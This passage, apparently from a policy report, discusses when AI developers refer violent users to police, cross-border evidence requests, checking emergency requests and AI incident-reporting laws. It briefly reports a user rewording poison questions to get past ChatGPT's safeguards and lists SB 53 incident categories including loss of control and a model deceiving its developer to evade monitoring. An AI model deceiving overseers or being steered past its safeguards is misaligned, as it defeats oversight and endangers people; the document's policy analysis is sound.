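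A named target, a stated intention and a new weapon within two days make this a fairly strong case for a referral. It is harder to say whether the woman committed a crime. The sheriff said that she later described using AI like a "diary". The Florida statute covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and a court may have to decide whether typing to a chatbot meets that condition. The developer doesn't need to resolve this before calling the police, because a referral is meant to prevent harm, not to secure a conviction. But it should expect that a call made out of concern for safety may lead to a prosecution for words alone.

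### Why most flags are wrong

Even very accurate classifiers will flag far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are rare. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack in a given year. Its classifiers flag 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flag only 0.01 percent of everyone else. That gives 900 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged user in a hundred is a plotter. A developer that sent every flag straight to the police would give them far more reports than they could investigate.

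Human review makes referrals more accurate. If reviewers pass on 95 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones, the police receive about 855 true referrals and 1,000 false ones, so slightly under half are correct. At 20 minutes a flag, the review would take about 20 full-time reviewers, which is affordable.

These invented figures can illustrate the effect of changing the threshold. The table adds a stricter and a looser set of reviewers, also with invented error rates.

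| Reviewers' threshold | True flags passed on | False flags passed on | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 630 | 100 | 86% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 891 | 5,000 | 15% |

A developer that moves from the strict threshold to the middle one reports 225 more plotters and 900 more innocent people, or four innocent people for each plotter. Many people would accept that tradeoff. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds only 36 more plotters and 4,000 more innocent people, or 111 for each plotter. Police would then find nothing six times out of seven, and may stop treating the referrals as urgent. Whether the threshold should be lower therefore depends on where it is now, which outsiders can't tell from a total alone, like OpenAI's.

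The result also depends heavily on the number of plotters. With 100 plotters instead of 1,000, the middle threshold would produce about 86 true referrals and the same 1,000 false ones, so only 8 percent of referrals would be correct. No choice of reviewers would catch the 100 plotters in the original example whom the classifiers never flagged.

The calculation counts true and false referrals but doesn't measure what happens after them. A true referral may fail to stop the attack. A false one may do some good if the user turns out to be suicidal and the police visit leads to treatment, but it may also end with police shooting a frightened person at home.

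### Should the law require more reports?

Eby argues for a legal minimum on the grounds that companies face no apparent consequences for setting their thresholds badly and "cannot be trusted" to set them. Companies also have a commercial reason not to report, since users may leave a service known for calling the police. Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modelled on the one for child abuse material. Providers would send a central tipline the serious threats that their algorithms flag, and a body of experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would take the hardest decisions away from people with a stake in the outcome and give small developers access to expertise they could not afford.

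In the base-rate example, a tipline that receives automated flags would give Van Dort's experts 100,000 innocent people's conversations a year from a single service, many of them about violence, illness or despair. The experts might judge the conversations more wisely than the company would, but those people lose privacy once their conversations leave the company, whatever the experts decide. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that mandatory sharing would add to existing concerns about surveillance, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots.

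Geist compares a reporting mandate to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. The commentator Amber Mac objects that chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Mac is right that a chatbot can encourage a plan as well as carry a message about it, but this is a good reason to regulate the model's answers and a weaker one to report what users write. A mandate would also raise a constitutional problem in Canada. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that even the present bill engages, and a law that made companies read conversations and hand them to the state would engage that right far more directly.

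Privacy advocates and some clinicians worry about how reporting affects users in distress, and police ought to worry too. Most people who confide violent thoughts never act on them. If they expect a police visit, some will stop confiding, and the developer will lose both the warning and the chance to calm them down or point them to help. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for chatbots, but therapy offers some evidence. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) estimated that US state laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn on therapists raised homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One study of a different profession can't settle the question, but it should make legislators less confident that more reporting would reduce deaths.

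A law that creates a duty to report must also specify when the duty applies. If it applies once a company knows of a threat, as the duty to report child abuse material does, a company can avoid it by reviewing fewer conversations. If it applies whenever a company should have known, it amounts to an order to monitor every user. If the fines are large, companies will also report doubtful cases to protect themselves.

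A legal duty to report would avoid most of these problems if it applied only when trained staff had concluded that a user was credibly planning to kill or seriously injure someone. But it would not have required a report in June 2025, because OpenAI had concluded that the user was not credibly planning such violence. Van Dort concedes that a mandatory law might not resolve cases like this.

An independent panel could have made a difference there. A dozen employees had read the messages and disagreed, and the final decision was made inside the company. OpenAI now has mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. This is an improvement, but OpenAI chooses the experts and doesn't say whether it has to follow their advice. A company would do better to send a case to two or three outside experts whenever trained reviewers disagree about a referral, ask for an answer within a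 few hours, and give a written reason if it overrules them. The panel would see dozens or hundreds of cases a year, not 100,000. When a life may be in danger that night, the incident lead should decide without waiting for the panel.

On the present evidence, developers should report a user when there is good reason to believe that the user intends to kill or seriously hurt real people and has begun to prepare. They should not require a date or a full plan in the chat. Whenever they relax their criteria, they should check past bans for cases that would now qualify. Legislators could usefully require developers to publish the criteria, the number of referrals and, as far as police will tell them, how many were right. Without those figures, legislators would be guessing when they set a threshold for reporting. Bill C-34 would impose some of these requirements. Geist argued in February that greater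 transparency was the clearest need, and that legislation might be necessary if companies resisted it.

### The example case at noon

The lead rated the case critical at 10:00 and has until noon to decide whether to report the user to the police. By 11:30, two reviewers have read the 12 conversations that the user deleted. In three of them, the user asks which hospital systems patients' lives depend on. None of them includes a date for an attack, and nothing in the 40 conversations shows that the user has got into the network.

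There are reasonable arguments against a referral. The user has lost a relative and is angry, and angry people say terrible things. The user hasn't shown much skill, the model refused some of the requests, and the user may really be writing a novel. Under the rule OpenAI applied in June 2025, the lack of a planned date might well have been enough to rule out a referral.

At 11:40 the lead decides to report. The hospital is real, and the user has a personal reason to hate it. The questions about the network began before any mention of a novel, and none of the conversations contains a character, a scene or a plot. The strongest evidence of a single plan is the three deleted conversations, which connect the intrusion to the deaths the user wished for. Fifty days of questions look more like preparation than an outburst on one bad evening. The lead can't rule out that the user is continuing with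 the second account or another company's model. Patients could die if the developer wrongly stays silent, which is worse than a mistaken referral that causes a grieving person an upsetting visit from the police.

If the Stored Communications Act applies at all, its emergency exception permits the disclosure because the lead sincerely believes that lives are in danger and that delay could lead to deaths. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act probably requires the disclosure if it covers the service.

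In the referral, the developer includes the full conversations about the hospital, including the model's answers and refusals, and the messages about the relative and the novel. It leaves out the user's unrelated conversations, but tells the police that it has done so and is preserving them. It reports that the second account shares a payment card with the first, without claiming that both belong to the same person. It also states that it knows of no weapon or successful intrusion, so that the police have less reason to arrive with guns drawn.

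The lead records in the case file that the decision would have changed if there had been a draft of the novel that predated the questions, or a written agreement showing that the hospital had hired the user to test its network.

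## Police cooperation when suspect, target and developer are in different countries

The lead in the example case has decided to report the German user, but no single police force can handle the whole case. German police can reach the user, Canadian police can help the hospital, and US authorities have power over the developer and its records.

A developer can volunteer information about a user in a referral, which can reach foreign police within hours or days. A foreign authority can also demand the information, but this usually involves more legal checks and can take months. Police mostly rely on volunteered information to stop an attack, but prosecutors often need to demand the records formally to prove a case in court.

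### Why referrals go through the FBI

OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported a user abroad to the FBI, which then told the authorities in the user's country. US law helps explain why they went through the FBI. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give messages to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a US federal, state or local agency. If the Act covers chatbots, a developer can't use that exception to send a conversation directly to foreign police. Sending a summary would probably break the rule too, because the substance of a message counts as its content. The developer may still give foreign police account records, such as a name or internet address.

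The FBI can pass the conversations on. It has staff in many US embassies, and the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets members send each other information from their own investigations without waiting for a request. The United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil are all members.

The EU's Digital Services Act can create a conflicting duty. Where Article 18 applies, the company has to send its report, including any relevant conversations, to the authorities of the member state concerned. A developer can largely satisfy both laws by calling the FBI and the German police at the same time, giving the conversations to the FBI and telling the German police who the user is and which FBI office has the file.

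### The Brazilian farmer

For almost two months in 2026, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. Police believe he wanted to stop paying child support. In one message he said that he had offered a gunman 50,000 reais, but that the man refused when he learned the victim was a child. According to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito de planejar matar* (2026), OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI, which informed the cyber operations laboratory at Brazil's justice ministry. The laboratory told the state's civil police, who identified the farmer and asked a court for search and arrest warrants.

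The ministry referred the case to the state police three days before the arrest, according to BBC News Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a hijo y fue arrestado* (2026). The police gave it priority because the messages suggested that the killing would happen by 20 June, and they arrested the farmer on 19 June. That was quick, given that they had to get warrants and reach a rural address. A further two-day delay at any stage would have meant arriving after the planned date. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI appears to have said when it first acted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the two months was spent on detection and how much on handovers.

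The search turned up four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which officers thought might point to suicide. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said the search had corroborated everything OpenAI supplied, which seems too strong. Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026) reported that the farmer had written of already having a gun, a rope and cyanide. The rope matches, and the bottles might contain cyanide, but police were still waiting for the test results in September, and the BBC's account of the search mentions no gun.

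After 54 days in custody, the farmer was freed on 13 August because of delays in the investigation. He had to wear an electronic tag and was banned from contacting his son or the boy's mother. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him. He admits writing the messages but denies that he meant to hurt the child, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Under Brazilian law a crime normally begins only when someone starts to carry it out, so the case depends heavily on whether there is evidence on his phone that he approached a gunman.

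The case may also depend on what ChatGPT told the farmer. Andrade said investigators received the farmer's details and messages but not the model's replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian reprint of the BBC's report. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court needs the whole exchange to judge whether the chatbot merely reacted or steered the conversation. OpenAI did not explain why the replies were missing.

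The gap matters to the police as well as to the defence. Investigators say the farmer reworded questions about poisons to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, but without the replies they cannot tell from the file whether he succeeded. Officers would want to know that before handling the four unlabelled bottles. The file also passed through two agencies before it reached the state police, and part of it could be lost at each handover. A developer should send a list of the files with their hashes, so that the last agency to receive them can check that it has everything.

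The referral may have saved a child's life, but it also led to a man being held for nearly eight weeks on evidence that was still incomplete three months later. Andrade told the BBC that this was the third such case in Brazil, so the country's courts will probably face the problem again.

### The South Korean threat

On 24 November 2026 a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost patience with Claude's answers and wrote that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and send explosives by freight. Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that Anthropic immediately gave the message and the user's information to the FBI, which asked South Korea's national police for help. The police traced the man using his internet address and other details, and went to his flat on the morning of 2 December with a tactical unit on standby.

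The officers found no explosives. The man said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, and the officers closed the case on the spot. Police told the news agency AFP that the threat was apparently made in jest, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). However, Lin and Yang (2026), in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*, cite the Korean broadcaster MBC as saying that police were still studying whether a threat typed to a chatbot, and not posted publicly, is punishable.

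Officers visited the man eight days after the message, which was enough time for him to ship a parcel to California if he had meant it. If he had only lost his temper, the delay just meant that they arrived long after he had calmed down. The FBI could at least protect the headquarters without waiting for anyone in Korea, which is a good reason to tell the police where the target is as well as the police where the suspect lives.

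Anthropic was both the target and the company deciding whether to report. Nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith, and a threat to send explosives is hard to ignore. But people who feel threatened may not judge a threat well, and a developer is likely to act faster for its own staff than for strangers. Someone who does not work in the threatened building should review such a case, using the same criteria as for threats against anyone else.

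### What a foreign authority can demand

The traditional way to get evidence from another country is to request it under a mutual legal assistance treaty, or MLAT, in which two states agree to collect evidence for each other. A German prosecutor who wants a California developer's records sends a request through the German justice authorities to the US Department of Justice. Lawyers there check it, often ask for more facts, and take it to a federal court. To get conversations, they have to show probable cause, the American standard for a search warrant. If the judge approves the request, the developer gives the data to the US authorities, who send it to Germany. A panel that reviewed US surveillance for President Obama in 2013 put the average wait at about ten months.

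Police can ask for data to be preserved before they formally request it. Members of the Budapest Convention run contact points that are open day and night. A German officer can use this network to ask the US to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the formal request follows.

Newer instruments try to shorten the wait, mostly by letting an investigator deal directly with the company.

| Instrument | Who asks whom | For what | How fast | In force? |
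|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAT | State to state | Any stored data, including conversations | Often many months | Yes, between the US and Germany, Canada, Brazil and South Korea, among others |
| Agreement under the US CLOUD Act | Foreign authority to US company, and the reverse | Any stored data, for serious crimes | The order sets the deadline | With the UK since 2022 and Australia since 2024 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Authority in one EU state to a company's office or representative in another | Any stored data; stricter rules for conversations | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applicable since 18 August 2026, except in Denmark |
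| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Authority to company for subscriber details; otherwise state to state | Subscriber and traffic data; conversations through emergency assistance | 30 days for a company to supply subscriber details | Apparently not; it needs five ratifications |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | State to state | Electronic evidence of crimes punishable by at least four years in prison | No general deadline | Apparently not; it needs 40 ratifications |

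The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, removes the bar on giving conversations to a foreign government that has an agreement with the United States. An order must concern a serious crime, name a particular person or account, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. A foreign government cannot use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States, or to infringe freedom of speech. The United States has held talks with Canada and the EU, but neither appears to have an agreement in force, so German and Canadian police can't use this route in the example case.

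The e-Evidence Regulation covers companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they keep the data. A prosecutor can order a company to identify a user for any offence. A judge has to approve an order for conversations, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities where the company has its European office can usually object, for instance over a manifest breach of fundamental rights, but not when the suspect lives in the country that issued the order and the crime took place there. This exception may well apply to the German user.

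The regulation covers services that store data for their users only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot's saved chat history arguably meets that test, but the point seems unsettled. US law may also forbid a disclosure that a European judge orders. The company can then object within ten days, and a court in the country that issued the order decides whether to uphold the order. Fines for ignoring an order can reach 2 percent of worldwide turnover, so a developer should work out before one arrives whether the regulation covers its chatbot and whether US law would forbid the disclosure.

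The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would help most with identifying the person behind an account, because an investigator could ask a company in another member state directly. It would help less with obtaining conversations, since those requests would still go through governments. The protocol also includes its own data protection rules.

The UN convention would cover many more countries, including some whose courts are not independent. It requires states to help one another with any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and human rights groups object that some governments punish criticism that severely. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. But the decision to refuse rests with the state that receives the request, and the user may never learn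 that the request was made.

The company's structure also affects where a request goes. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and most others through an American one. A German request about a German user therefore goes to Dublin under Irish law, normally through government channels. Either company may sometimes answer foreign legal process directly, if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with its governing law and with human rights standards.

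### How often governments ask

OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 gives both the number of requests received and the number that led to a disclosure. The table also includes the second half of 2024, from OpenAI's earlier report, and the first half of 2026, for which OpenAI's transparency page lists only requests received.

| Type of request | July–Dec 2024: received / data disclosed | July–Dec 2025: received / data disclosed | Jan–June 2026: received |
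|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 57 / 43 | 224 / 146 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 13 / 10 | 75 / 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for account details (non-content) and for conversations (content) each grew about elevenfold in 18 months. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 percent of non-content requests and 83 percent of content requests. The higher rate for content makes sense because police normally need a judge's warrant to request it. The disclosures covered 307 and 84 accounts respectively, so a single request can affect several people.

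Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same half-year. It provided data for both content requests and for seven of the 20 non-content requests. It received no emergency requests and seven preservation requests, which covered 29 accounts.

None of these tables breaks down the requests by country, so readers can't tell how many came from abroad or from which governments. National security demands are counted separately, and OpenAI may report them only as a range, which was 0 to 249. The companies could answer much of the criticism about surveillance by publishing a count for each country.

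Referrals appear to have become more common than requests in emergencies. OpenAI made 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far more than the number of emergency requests it received in the previous half-year.

### Checking an emergency request

An emergency request doesn't require a court order, which makes it attractive to anyone who could not get one. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who posed as police. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were sending fraudulent requests from hacked government email accounts, some of them foreign. A real police address is therefore weak evidence that a police officer wrote the message.

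OpenAI accepts government requests only through an online portal. An emergency request must name the officer, describe the danger, specify the data and the period it covers, and explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would avert the harm. These requirements help expose careless forgeries, but someone who has hijacked an officer's email account may also be able to get into the portal, and can write a plausible story.

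The developer should therefore call the agency back and speak to the officer's supervisor or duty desk. It should use a number it looked up itself, ideally before the emergency, rather than one given in the request. If it has never dealt with the force, it can ask the FBI's staff at the embassy in that country, or the country's contact point under the Budapest Convention, to confirm that the officer and the case are real. A good team can do all this in about half an hour. The developer has reason to be suspicious of an officer who insists there is no time for a phone call.

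An AI developer may hold a user's conversations, which a phone company usually doesn't, so it may be able to check an officer's claim against them. If an officer says that a user is about to attack a school, a reviewer can look for signs of it in the account. Finding none proves little, since the user may have planned the attack elsewhere. But if the account belongs to a journalist who has spent the month asking about corruption in that officer's force, the developer should refuse and ask for a court order.

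When an emergency request from police is genuine, the developer should disclose only what they need to respond to the emergency. Police looking for someone who is about to kill usually need a name and recent IP addresses first, and can seek the rest with a warrant. Someone should review every emergency disclosure the next day. If the request turns out to be forged, the developer has to warn the user, who may be in danger from whoever sent it.

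OpenAI did not report why nine of the emergency requests in late 2025 led to no disclosure. The requests could have been forged, incomplete or about accounts that did not exist.

### States that punish dissent

A request for information can be alarming even when it really comes from the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had the model edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI took these reports as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. If that user's colleagues asked OpenAI to identify someone they called a dangerous extremist, the company would have good reason to doubt that the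 person was one.

OpenAI's policy requires legal process to be consistent with international human rights norms, and Anthropic rejects requests that are overly broad, vague or legally deficient. Staff handling an urgent request need more concrete criteria. They can first ask what the user is accused of doing. Planning to poison a water supply is a crime almost everywhere, while "insulting the state" or "extremism" may mean a joke or a protest. They should then ask whether an independent court could review the case and what is likely to happen to the suspect in custody. If torture, a secret trial or the death penalty is likely, that should count heavily against disclosure even when the crime is real.

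A developer should group countries in advance, with outside advice, by the risk that their police would misuse information about users, and revise the groups when governments change. It should not answer any direct police requests from the highest-risk group. This will sometimes hinder a legitimate murder investigation, because the police will have to go through a treaty, if there is one. The developer should accept that, because it cannot take back a dissident's name once the secret police have it.

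Referrals are harder, because the developer may know of a plot that nobody else has discovered. Suppose a user in a country that tortures prisoners is preparing to bomb a market. If the developer stays silent, dozens of people could die. If it reports the user, the authorities could torture the user and perhaps relatives who knew nothing. The developer can first try to protect the market without naming the user, for example by giving the place and date to a trusted government that can pass on a warning. If a warning would not be enough and the plan is credible, the developer should give the name. Reasonable people could disagree with this grim choice, but the people at the market have done nothing to put themselves at risk.

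A developer that reports to the FBI still faces this decision, because the FBI may forward the report to the user's government, as it did with Brazil and South Korea. A developer that fears abuse has to say so at the start, ask where the information will go, and withhold the user's identity until it gets an answer, though it still can't control what the FBI does afterwards.

### Routing the example case

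Germany and Canada both have independent courts and no death penalty, so the lead has no human rights reason to withhold information. The example assumes that the developer serves European users directly from California and has a legal representative in Ireland. In Germany, reports under Article 18 go to the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), the federal criminal police, although state police would normally visit the user. The times below are illustrative and fairly optimistic.

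| California | Germany | Step | What could cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | 20:45 | The lead calls the FBI, sends the conversations and asks it to alert Germany and Canada | The file lands in a general queue for tips |
| 11:55 | 20:55 | A colleague gives the BKA the user's name, internet addresses and the FBI's reference number | The developer has no tested number for the night desk |
| 12:05 | 21:05 | The colleague tells the RCMP that the FBI has an urgent report for Canada | The officer on duty doesn't know whom to ask at the FBI |
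| 13:00 | 22:00 | The FBI forwards the conversations to both countries | Someone has to approve the release |
| 13:30 | 22:30 | The BKA identifies the user's home and calls the state police | The account name is false, or the internet provider has deleted its records |
| 15:00 | 00:00 | The state police decide whether to visit or search | They have 40 conversations to read and nobody to explain them |

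If everyone acts quickly, officers could be at the door a little over three hours after the call. The Korean case took eight days, and the steps in the table would take about a week if each waited for the next working day. A developer can reduce most of the delays in advance by testing its contact numbers and keeping a reviewer available all night to answer questions.

Precise connection data can also save hours. Many mobile customers share one internet address at once, so the BKA needs the time of each connection to the second, the time zone and the port number, which distinguishes those customers. Within days, some internet providers delete the records that link an address to a customer, so the developer should send the most recent connections first.

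If the FBI can't forward the conversations within the hour, the lead should give them to the BKA directly. This carries some legal risk in the United States, so the developer should get a lawyer's advice on it long before day 0. In Germany a judge normally has to authorise a home search, but prosecutors and police can order one themselves if waiting would defeat the purpose of the search.

The slower work of gathering evidence starts once the user is in custody or has turned out to be harmless. For a trial, a German judge can send an e-Evidence order to the developer's representative in Ireland and expect the logs within ten days. If the developer objects that US law forbids it to hand over the conversations, the prosecutor may have to use the mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) instead and wait for months. Canadian investigators need the US–Canada treaty to get the logs and a separate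 request to Germany to get the user's laptop. These delays are tolerable because the legal hold keeps the developer from deleting the logs.

The second account could take the longest, because the police have to ask the business customer for its conversations. Anthropic encourages governments to go to the customer first in any case. If that customer is a software firm in a fourth country, investigators need another request, and the firm may delete its logs before that request is completed.

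## Reports the law requires to regulators

By the afternoon of day 0, police in three countries know about the German user. The lead still has to work out whether the law requires a report to a regulator. A regulator can't stop the user, and reporting to one should never delay a call to the police. Lawmakers want these reports because developers know far more than governments about what people can do with a model.

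California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require developers to report serious events. These laws are aimed mostly at mass casualties and models that escape control, and they often don't cover a person's use of a chatbot to plan an attack.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report any critical safety incident, which the law defines as one of four events:

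- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

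Only the second is likely to cover an attack by a user, and it is very narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

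The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which took place six weeks after SB 53 took effect, probably doesn't qualify because the shooter killed eight people and planned the attack herself. A shooting with 60 victims probably wouldn't qualify either, because advice on guns or buildings isn't on the law's list. A mass poisoning might qualify if the model gave expert help with a chemical weapon. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which resembles OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case.

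Three of the four categories require actual harm, partly because of a political compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The fourth category still has no harm requirement, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, so a user who deceives the model doesn't trigger it.

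New York's legislature first passed a broader list of reportable incidents than California's. According to the National Law Review, it included malicious use of a model's weights, critical failures of a developer's controls and unauthorised use of a frontier model. The German user's conversations might have counted as unauthorised use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York has since replaced its list with California's, and that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

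The definition also weakens California's most urgent deadline, which gives a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require that somebody has already suffered harm, so a credible plot to kill people tomorrow doesn't trigger the deadline.

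### What each law requires

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, with its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same four categories | A serious incident: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed or operated in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
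| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; apparently also 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved | The same four items | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, and the response; later, a root-cause analysis |
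| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may share reports with other agencies | Apparently similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
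| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

Illinois isn't in the table, but an event outside the four shared categories doesn't trigger a reporting deadline there either. For an event inside them, a developer should take the deadline and penalty from Illinois's signed Act, because states with the same definition can set different deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days.

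New York's 72-hour deadline runs from the developer's determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), whereas California's runs from discovery. A slow investigation could therefore postpone the New York deadline, so a developer should record both when it first had good reason to suspect an incident and when it reached a conclusion.

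All frontier developers must report, but California's penalty applies only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to report attempted attacks, it would be bound by that promise, even though the law itself doesn't require such reports.

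Reports under New York's RAISE Act go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will enforce some provisions and the state attorney general will enforce others. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says private citizens can't sue under the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight.

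### The European duty

The EU's reporting threshold is much lower. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, one death can make an event a serious incident, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. The duty to report falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's compute threshold. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that it is unusual to place this duty on the model's provider as well as on the organisation that suffered the incident.

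The Act sets no number of days. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets four deadlines. They run from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- **10 days** for a death
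- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

A developer that has signed the code reports an incident when a connection between its model and the harm is reasonably likely, even if it has no proof that the model caused the harm. It sends an initial report to the European AI Office, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report covers the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, details that would be hard to provide if the developer had deleted its logs.

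The Act is less clear about whether misuse always counts. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, and a model that answers a dangerous question may be working exactly as its developer built it. However, the words "incident" and "indirectly" suggest that a malfunction isn't necessary. When somebody has died, a developer would be unwise to rely on the opposite reading, because the fine can reach 3 percent of its turnover.

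### When cybersecurity and privacy laws apply

Most cybersecurity and privacy laws require the organisation whose systems or data an attacker has compromised to report it. When a model has aided the attack, that organisation is usually the target. The developer must report under these laws only if the attacker also got into the developer's systems or obtained personal data it held.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential and important services, requires organizations to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A German hospital would have to meet those deadlines after a serious intrusion. An AI developer might also fall under NIS2, for instance because it sells cloud computing, but an attack on someone else's network doesn't normally disrupt the developer's own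 service.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must notify a privacy regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can send the details in stages. An AI developer could trigger this duty while responding to an attack, for example by giving a user's conversations to a criminal who has forged an emergency request. This is an unauthorised disclosure of personal data, and the 72 hours start when the developer realises the mistake. The duty may also apply if an attacker takes over someone else's account and reads the chats in it. If an attacker uses a business customer's stolen API key to reach personal data, the developer usually has to tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer notifies the regulator.

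In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin when a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026, so a developer's lawyers should confirm the rule's status before relying on those deadlines. Under the proposal, the organisation that experiences the incident must report it, so a developer whose model helped someone break into a power company would have no duty under the rule unless its own systems were also compromised.

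### Reports so far, and the lack of a federal law

Outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed. Neither the European AI Office nor California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) appears to have published a count yet. California accepts reports through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports once a year, beginning on 1 January 2027.

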